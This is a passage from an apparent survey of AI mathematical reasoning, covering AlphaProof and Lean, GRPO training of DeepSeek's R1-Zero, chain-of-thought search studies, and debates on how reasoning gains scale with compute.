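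A model can instead write a whole proof in one go and submit it to Lean. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trains a model this way, with a reward only after Lean has compiled the complete proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds a reward for each tactic, based on whether Lean accepts it. These rewards provide the step-by-step signal that process reward models are trained to estimate, without a search tree or a learned judge.

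The same paper has results for both approaches, using models of 7 billion parameters. ProofNet is a set of undergraduate mathematics problems.

| System | Budget per problem | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, whole proofs | 32 proofs | 48% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tree search | 3,200 search steps | 55.0% | 21.5% |
| STP-Lean with rewards for each tactic, whole proofs | 32 proofs | 57.1% | 18.6% |

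Tree search improved DeepSeek's model on both miniF2F and ProofNet, though the budgets aren't equivalent and the gain may partly come from extra computation. Better training without tree search produced about the same gain on miniF2F and a smaller one on ProofNet.

### General models catch up

In July 2025 OpenAI said that an unreleased language model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's Olympiad, enough for gold. It solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the students' time limits and without the internet, code or a proof assistant, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI ran the test itself, and three former Olympiad medallists graded the proofs.

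OpenAI described the model as a general reasoner not trained specifically for the Olympiad. It credited the model's performance to recent advances in reinforcement learning and heavy computation while the model was answering. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by Willison, said that the model thinks for hours. The company did not publish the model's design or its cost per problem. The Decoder saw hints that several agents might have worked together, which could amount to a form of search.

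Google reported an official gold-medal result the same month in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). In Deep Think mode, Gemini explores several possible solutions in parallel before it answers. This is also a form of search, but much looser than AlphaProof's tree search.

By September 2026, general models were solving problems harder than the Olympiad's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6 percent on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a benchmark that OpenAI funded. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 percent, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0 percent. The benchmark checks final answers, so the score doesn't show that the reasoning was rigorous. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave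 as its developers intend), and its announcement doesn't describe any tree search or self-play.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published ten new results from an internal version of Astra. According to the company's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no instances of `sorry`, the word that marks a missing step. AlphaProof used Lean to guide its search at every step, while Astra used it after finding the argument. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success at a similar cost.

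On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. OpenAI's earlier claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had involved a large swarm of agents, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports.

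Outsiders can't check the account of how the model worked, because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families of results and did not release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims about a single prompt and a single agent as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

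The proofs themselves are easier to check, at least where a Lean version exists. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the solved problems had one when OpenAI released the manuscripts. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results were formalised after those changes.

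### Separating the verifier from the tree

AlphaProof is good evidence that AlphaZero's method works outside games when the verifier is exact. Search found proofs that the network alone would rarely have written, training on them made later searches more efficient, and repeating this cycle kept improving the system for 80,000 TPU-days. DeepMind also showed that developers can build a curriculum when self-play doesn't provide one, although DeepMind started with a million problems written by people.

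The general models weaken the case for tree search. They reached gold where AlphaProof had reached silver, took hours instead of days, and are now reported to have produced results on open research problems. This isn't a controlled comparison of methods, because the contests were in different years and AlphaProof's network is small. But the gold results show that a system can reach this level while reasoning in ordinary language.

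This doesn't show that these models succeeded without search. They may search within a chain of thought, as R1 does. OpenAI has not disclosed what else runs while its models work, or whether it used Lean to reward them in training. If it did, exact verification would help explain their success too, and the two routes would differ mainly in whether the search needs an explicit tree.

Formal proofs have a clear advantage over proofs in ordinary language when the answers are unknown, because a program can check them exactly. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Feedback from experts suggested that at least five proofs were probably right, but the experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital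 Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. A Lean proof would have established correctness without expert review, provided that the formal statement matched the question.

That condition limits what AlphaProof can contribute to general reasoning. Lean can't check whether a statement captures what a person meant or whether the result is worth having. AlphaProof also worked within a fixed library of known concepts. Research mathematics requires inventing new ones, which Hubert and colleagues regard as a considerable next step.

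## Reasoning trained by reinforcement without a search tree

OpenAI hasn't published how it trains its reasoning models, but DeepSeek has described its method in detail. The clearest example is R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### One step of training

DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Each step has four parts:

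1. The model writes a group of G complete solutions to the same question.
2. A verifier checks every final answer. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the reward r is 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm compares each solution's reward with those of the whole group to calculate the solution's advantage, A.
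4. Training adjusts the parameters so that solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage of solution i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose 2 of 16 solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.125, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If 14 of the 16 are correct, a correct solution gets only +0.4 and a wrong one gets −2.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

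A large update based on so few samples could damage the model, so GRPO limits the change by maximising

J(θ) = average of min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × KL(π_θ, π_ref)

Here ρ_i is the probability of solution i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, making a correct solution more than 1.2 times as probable as before would not increase J any further. DeepSeek used a much looser ε of 10 for R1, because tight limits cancelled too much of the update. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

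GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a learned value function to calculate advantages. The value function is usually a network about as large as the policy, so dropping it saves a lot of memory. *DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason to drop it, which is specific to long reasoning. A model may write a wrong step and correct it thousands of tokens later, so the final result is hard to predict from a partial solution.

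DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters. With its usual setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly matched GRPO after tuning. The better setting relies on the final reward instead of the value function's later estimates, which fits DeepSeek's explanation. GRPO has a drawback too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run it with far more samples per question, because a solution's advantage depends entirely on the other solutions in its group.

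### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked solutions, because solutions written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them. DeepSeek prompted the model only to give some reasoning followed by an answer, and weighted the reward equally between the correctness of the answer and following this format.

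The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. Programs compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. AlphaProof solves this problem by checking proofs in Lean. The science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, which gives a weaker signal because a guess can be right. If a model guesses randomly 16 times on a question with four options, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one guess is right, and GRPO would reinforce whatever reasoning came before it.

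In each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek estimated the cost at 202,000 dollars, excluding pretraining and assuming a rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour.

During training, R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent, while accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there.

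R1-Zero also wrote longer solutions as training went on. DeepSeek reports that it began to check its work, reconsider earlier steps and try alternative approaches, although it had not been shown examples of this during reinforcement learning. In the best-known example, an intermediate version was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. The published extract ends before the answer, so readers can't tell from it whether restarting helped.

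DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's output, and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common after step 8,000. These counts are harder to interpret because the solutions also grew longer, and longer solutions contain more of most words. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and AIME accuracy also jumped then. The model clearly did more checking in total, but the counts don't show how much more it did per page of reasoning.

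The base model may also have picked up these habits in pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. It says this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that RLVR can make an occasional skill reliable, but much weaker evidence that it can create skills the base model lacks.

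R1-Zero's text was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on rewritten solutions, a reward for staying in one language, and training on general tasks. R1 scored only two points higher on the AIME, so R1-Zero already had nearly all the gain in competition mathematics.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

R1-Zero's name invites comparison with AlphaZero, and the two training loops do match in places.

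| Part | AlphaZero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random network | Language model pretrained on human text |
| Search in training | 800 simulations for every move | 16 separate solutions to each question |
| Value function | Learned estimate for any position | None, though the group's average reward does a small part of its job |
| Opponent | Latest version of itself | None, only a fixed set of questions |
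| Final result | Win, draw or loss under the rules | The answer matches, or the code passes its tests |
| What the policy learns from | The search's probabilities at every move | The advantage of each whole solution |
| Search after training | A tree for every move | No tree, one long chain of thought |

The two systems are most alike in how they score the final result. In both, an automatic check supplies a signal that the network's own mistakes can't corrupt.

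The group's average reward estimates how likely the model is to solve the question from the start, so it resembles a value function for the root of the tree. It gives no estimate for any later point. A solution of 10,000 tokens gets one advantage, which applies equally to every token, including any mistaken steps.

GRPO can still learn which steps are good, but only by comparing many solutions. Suppose 8 of 16 solutions to an algebra problem are correct, so each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Five of the six solutions that begin by factoring are correct, as are three of the ten that begin by expanding. The advantages add up to +4 for factoring and −4 for expanding, so the update favours factoring even though nothing judged that step directly. This works poorly for a step that appears in only one solution, because there is nothing to compare it with. AlphaZero avoids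 this problem because its search compares the moves at every position.

The model's group of attempts also resembles an opponent in that a solution gets a positive advantage only by beating the average of the others, which rises as the model improves. But AlphaZero's opponent created new and harder positions as it got stronger, whereas R1-Zero's questions stayed the same.

### Sampling and checking as policy improvement

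R1-Zero's training has no lookahead, but sampling and checking can still improve a policy, as in the example of the model with eight attempts at a puzzle. With the same 10 percent success rate, a group of 16 contains at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 0.81. In the limit, a system that keeps writing until a solution passes produces each solution y to question x with probability

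π′(y | x) = π(y | x) × r(y) / p

where p is the model's success rate and r(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. At p = 0.1, every correct solution becomes ten times as likely and every wrong one disappears. GRPO moves the model part of the way in this direction, and the next round of sampling starts from the improved model. This is the logic of expert iteration with the simplest possible expert.

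Reinforcement without a search tree has one advantage over AlphaZero's search, which can make a policy worse if the value estimates are wrong. Without the tree, improvement depends only on the verifier, so if the verifier is exact, the improved policy π′ is always right.

The method works only if the model samples correct solutions often enough, which is the coverage condition. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of producing a correct solution in a group of 16, and it would need about 1,700 samples to raise that chance to 81 percent. If its success rate is zero, no number of samples is enough.

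A value function would help most between these extremes. Consider a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. A search that could recognise each wrong step immediately would need about two tries per step, or 20 steps in all. A model can get the same benefit without a tree if it notices a mistake while writing and goes back to try something else. It therefore matters whether a chain of thought can work as a search.

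### Can a model search in its chain of thought?

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested this directly with Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. They wrote 12 simple search programs and used them to generate 500,000 searches as text, including the dead ends and backtracking. In one example, the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target is 18. The search tries five first steps, follows several branches that fail, returns to 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12, and finishes with 30 − 12 = 18.

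They then trained two small language models from scratch, each with 250 million parameters. One learned from the searches and the other from clean solutions to the same problems. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51 percent and the other 26 percent, even though only 57 percent of the searches had ended in a solution. This supports DeepSeek's decision not to train R1-Zero on clean solutions. The model trained on searches did slightly worse than the programs it had learned from, but it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers itself.

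Gandhi and colleagues then let the model improve on its own results. In the simpler of two methods, it generated 100,000 correct searches, trained on them and repeated the process. This added about 5 percentage points over three rounds, after which the gains stopped. The second method, which used a value network, added about 6. The improved models also solved about 4 percent of the problems that none of the 12 programs had solved, which they could not have done by copying any one program.

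The experiment covered a single arithmetic game, and a search with five starting numbers could run to 60,000 tokens. Gandhi and colleagues expected methods with an explicit tree to be more efficient in the short term but thought learned search might do better later. It remained unclear whether a model that learns to search in one field can do so in another. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) extends the method by taking one of the model's own failed searches, inserting the next correct step where the search went wrong, and letting the model continue. The model can then learn from a successful search that still resembles its own writing.

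In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) compared a search run outside the model with one the model writes out in its text. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model only on records of chess, Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions), Connect Four and Hex. The model could predict the next position, list the legal moves and estimate the value of each.

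In the external version, MCTS called the model for every position, and no game engine supplied the rules in chess. The model's estimated Elo rating was 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations and 3,209 with 2,000. These ratings are approximate because Schultz and colleagues calibrated them against chess programs rated at fast time limits that their system couldn't meet.

For the internal version, they wrote small search trees as text and fine-tuned the model to write such trees itself before choosing a move. The model built a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 positions, and it played better when it wrote larger trees. In one position, its first estimate favoured a move to d6, but after writing out the search it found the only winning move, a capture on g6.

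This is a best case, because superhuman chess programs such as Stockfish had supplied the values for both versions. The model's developers had also designed the search procedure it learned. Schultz and colleagues say that designing a good value function for ordinary conversation remains an open question.

### Whether reasoning models act on their lookahead

R1-Zero and similar models learned from rewards, with no prescribed form of search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how such models plan in four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose this game because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess.

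Researchers ran a tournament of 27 language models and analysed 9,696 chains of thought from the 14 whose full reasoning was available. GPT-5 converted each chain into a tree of the moves it mentioned, and a comparison with human annotations confirmed that the trees were accurate. On average, the models looked between 1.0 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. Earlier research had estimated 4 to 6 for people, though by a different method, so the comparison is rough. Models that considered more candidate moves won more games, but once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

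They then tried to predict the models' moves in two main ways. The first scored the positions at the ends of the written branches and passed the scores back up the tree, assuming that each player would choose the best reply. The second scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. It predicted better for every model they could test. Where the two disagreed and one was right, the second was right 1,236 times and the first 512 times. In AlphaZero's terms, the models expanded the tree but did almost no backup.

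To test cause and effect, the researchers deleted paragraphs from the chains of thought of three models and had each model choose again.

| Paragraphs removed | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and the whole branch on the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Final decision and the largest branch on another move | 0.0–1.2% |
| As in the second row, but with the paragraphs on the immediate move restored | 2.5–4.5% |
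| As in the fourth row, with the deeper paragraphs restored too | 2.1–3.7% |

The written reasoning clearly affected the choice, but the deeper lookahead added almost nothing. This evidence is imperfect because a paragraph about the immediate move may already contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead. The prediction test doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same finding.

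Chen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The networks may be bad at passing values back through a long text, they may have learned other rules of thumb, or they may perform better by ignoring distant positions because their predictions of those positions are unreliable. The third would resemble MuZero's results in Atari.

These results cover only one game and shouldn't be extended to all reasoning. A player choosing a move has to consider the opponent's best reply, so values must be passed back up the tree. In Countdown or algebra, one successful branch is enough, and a model can abandon a branch that fails. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that these models have learned AlphaZero's kind of planning than against the idea that they search at all.

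### Is this an AlphaZero-style method?

The best argument for calling this training "AlphaZero-style" is that GRPO's objective has the same form as AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's visit counts approximately maximise expected value minus a penalty for moving away from the network's priors, and GRPO maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. AlphaZero applies its objective to each move, while GRPO applies its objective to whole solutions. In both methods, the improved behaviour becomes the starting point for the next round.

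Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search* that a language model can absorb the search itself. They train a second language model alongside the first and claim that its policy becomes equivalent to an AlphaZero-like search in the limit, without a separate value or reward model. They report better results than language models with MCTS on mathematics and planning. But their method learns from preferences between answers rather than through RLVR, so the claimed equivalence does not show that R1-Zero learned a similar search.

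The case against calling R1-Zero AlphaZero-style is that it never played against itself and its training never evaluated an unfinished solution. The "Zero" means only that DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions after pretraining. DeepSeek's own summary of what the training needed lists hard questions, a reliable verifier, enough computing power and a pretrained model that already had the potential to reason, but not tree search or self-play.

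RLVR is more accurately described as a form of expert iteration that replaces tree search with repeated attempts. R1-Zero supports the moderate claim, which proposes starting from human text and continuing with reinforcement learning, at least where programs can check the answers. It provides little support for the strong claim, which rejects starting from human text. It also gives little reason to expect AlphaZero's long improvement to recur in language models, because GRPO does not produce harder questions, so developers have to find them.

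## How the gains grow with computing power

DeepSeek spent about 202,000 dollars on R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and the largest AI companies can spend far more. The Scale premise is that spending more would keep improving reasoning. The cleanest measurements of how gains grow with computing power come from a board game.

### Training and search in Hex

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero players of Hex, the connection game that Anthony and colleagues had used. He chose Hex because he could make it harder by enlarging the board, from 3 × 3 up to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other in about 700 million games, and calculated Elo ratings. He set the top of the scale using MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these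 sizes. The project took about 600 hours on consumer graphics cards.

On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed at the level of random play for a while, climbed steadily, and then flattened out at perfect play. During the climb, ten times as much compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The curves from small boards also predicted those from larger ones, so a researcher could forecast the result of a large experiment from several small ones.

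Jones then varied how many positions trained players searched for each move, from 1 to 512. With ten times the training compute, a player could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. If one network needed to search 300 positions to reach a certain rating, a network with ten times the training would need about 20. The savings end once a player searches only one position. The size of the savings surprised Jones, who had expected the same gain to take much less test-time compute than training compute. He suggested the explanation was that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve play in every position.

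Jones also noticed that a simple contest gives the same odds. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, the player with twice the compute wins two times in three. He thought this might be a coincidence.

Neumann and Gros found curves for Connect Four and Pentago similar to those for Hex (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). Researchers can follow the curves in these games all the way to perfect play, but nobody knows what the maximum is for general reasoning.

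### What a logarithmic axis means for cost

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published two charts of accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimated that each covered a hundredfold increase. By his reading, a hundred times more test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent.

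Both axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that every equal gain in accuracy costs a multiple of the previous one. Ord treats the slope for reinforcement learning as half the slope for test-time compute, which gives these costs for a model that starts at 20 percent:

| Target accuracy | Increase in test-time compute | Or increase in reinforcement learning compute |
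|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3× | 10× |
| 50% | 10× | 100× |
| 65% | 32× | 1,000× |
| 80% | 100× | 10,000× |

The last figure is sensitive to small errors in reading the chart. A rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute implies that the full 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much. In a later OpenAI chart that included o3, the successor to o1, scores rose from 26 to 88 percent over a ten-thousandfold increase, which implies about 7,400 times as much compute for the same 60 points. By all these estimates, scaling up reinforcement learning still raises scores on this benchmark far less than scaling up test-time compute by the same factor.

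Studies with published axes find curves of the same general shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted one to experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the average reward on new questions of the same kind as the training questions, and C is the compute used. R₀ is the starting reward, A is the reward's upper limit, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours.

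| Compute (GPU-hours) | Reward | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Rewards measured only up to 100,000 GPU-hours would appear to follow a straight line, and extending that line would predict a reward of 0.73 after the next tenfold increase, which is above the ceiling. The study used its curve to predict the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run of its training recipe, ScaleRL, and the result matched closely.

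Developers can also raise the limit on performance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes using a larger model as the most effective way to do this in these experiments. One larger model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model after one-sixth as much reinforcement learning.

Forecasts of the gains from added compute are much less reliable for language models than for Hex. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that fitted curves extrapolated well to about twice the measured compute in mathematics, but less consistently in coding and planning.

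### Noam Brown's case for longer thinking

Noam Brown of OpenAI, who built the champion poker program Libratus, thinks the field still underestimates test-time compute. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, an interview by Francois Chaubard, he argues that reporting one benchmark score per model stopped making sense when reasoning models arrived. He would plot the score against compute or cost, because the same model can go from mediocre to excellent as its budget grows.

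Chaubard raised a good objection with Brown. Suppose a model has seen only bubble sort, a slow way of putting a list in order, and nobody has yet invented the faster merge sort. Chaubard doubted that any amount of thinking would lead the model to merge sort. Brown agreed that a model trained only on bubble sort probably wouldn't find it, and said that this is why pretraining data needs to be diverse. If the model has any chance of finding the faster method, checking that it is faster is easy. The gains from test-time compute therefore depend on coverage, just as the gains from training on verified answers do.

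Brown thinks that a large enough network with enough reinforcement learning could in principle do without human data, but that this isn't practical. He says the approach worked for AlphaZero but not very well in StarCraft, probably because StarCraft has so many possible actions.

Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* also discusses two other limits, cost and time. If a model already thinks for three hours, doing a hundred times as much thinking in sequence takes twelve and a half days. Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost.

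### Ord and Epoch AI on who pays

Ord accepts that developers have so far been able to scale up reinforcement learning enormously at little cost, because it began at about 1 percent of the compute they used for pretraining. He estimates that by October 2025 they had increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling total training cost. But a chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 had already used about as much compute as pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies total training cost by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten.

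He blames the small amount of information in a reward, which he estimates is less than a ten-thousandth of what pretraining provides for the same computation. He concludes that further progress will have to come mostly from models thinking longer, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, but this step is weaker. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He says that Jones and Epoch AI both put the equivalent increase in test-time compute at about 1,000 times, and he squares that to get a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. But Jones's ratio is 15 times the test-time compute for every 10 times the training compute, so a hundredfold increase in training compute is equivalent to only 225 times the test-time compute. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000, which is still far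 beyond any developer's budget, so the correction doesn't change his conclusion. Applying a ratio from Hex to language models is more questionable than the arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra thinking is often cheaper than extra reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already solve, but disputes how long thinking stays expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, an 8.6-fold drop. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. That is about fivefold a year (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2), the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

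Epoch AI also considers the evidence about reinforcement learning thin because it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis. Better algorithms can change the slope, too. ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, although both ran at much smaller scales than o1 and o3.

The two sides partly measure different things. Epoch AI's figures describe the falling cost of an ability that some model already has, while Ord is concerned with the cost of reaching a new one. Both can be right. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that some of the rise in cost comes from larger tasks. A model uses more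 tokens to write a whole program than to fix a line, just as a person would spend more hours on it.

General models have improved a great deal since Ord made his estimate, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used on reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether the returns were better than he estimated.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

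All these curves measure how often a model succeeds, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and researchers treat pass@256 as a rough limit of what the model can do.

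Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
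| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy rose steeply, while the set of problems the model could ever solve shrank slightly. The same happened with other model families and in code and visual reasoning. In a separate comparison on the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's count, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rare successes. For five of six hard AIME problems, at least one solution was sound.

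Yue and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving without an obvious limit. They think the pretraining that lets a language model find its first rewards also keeps its attempts close to what it already knows. Training the model on solutions from a stronger model did raise the whole pass@k curve, but they left open whether much larger runs of reinforcement learning would too.

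NVIDIA researchers replied the next month in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) supports this for subjects where the base model struggles, since longer training gives it time to adapt. In its experiments, training on hard problems added little to overall accuracy but did the most to expand the model's abilities.

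*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256, the chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, is already almost 100 percent. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model loses rare solutions to other problems. During ordinary training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. In the experiments in *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4 percent.

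Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems with few or no successes. Pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, a gain of three problems out of 30, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7 percent. On two larger benchmarks the method only matched the base model. Both scored 78.5 percent on one, and the method scored 81.1 percent against the base model's 80.9 on the other. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can add some ability, though not much at this scale. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

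In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got a larger effect by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average across five models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. These examples showed the model correct solutions it could not reach by itself, so the result is better evidence for guided training than for reinforcement learning alone.

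Evidence from inside the networks gives more support to the idea that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. But these new features could be making the model more reliable at solutions it could already find.

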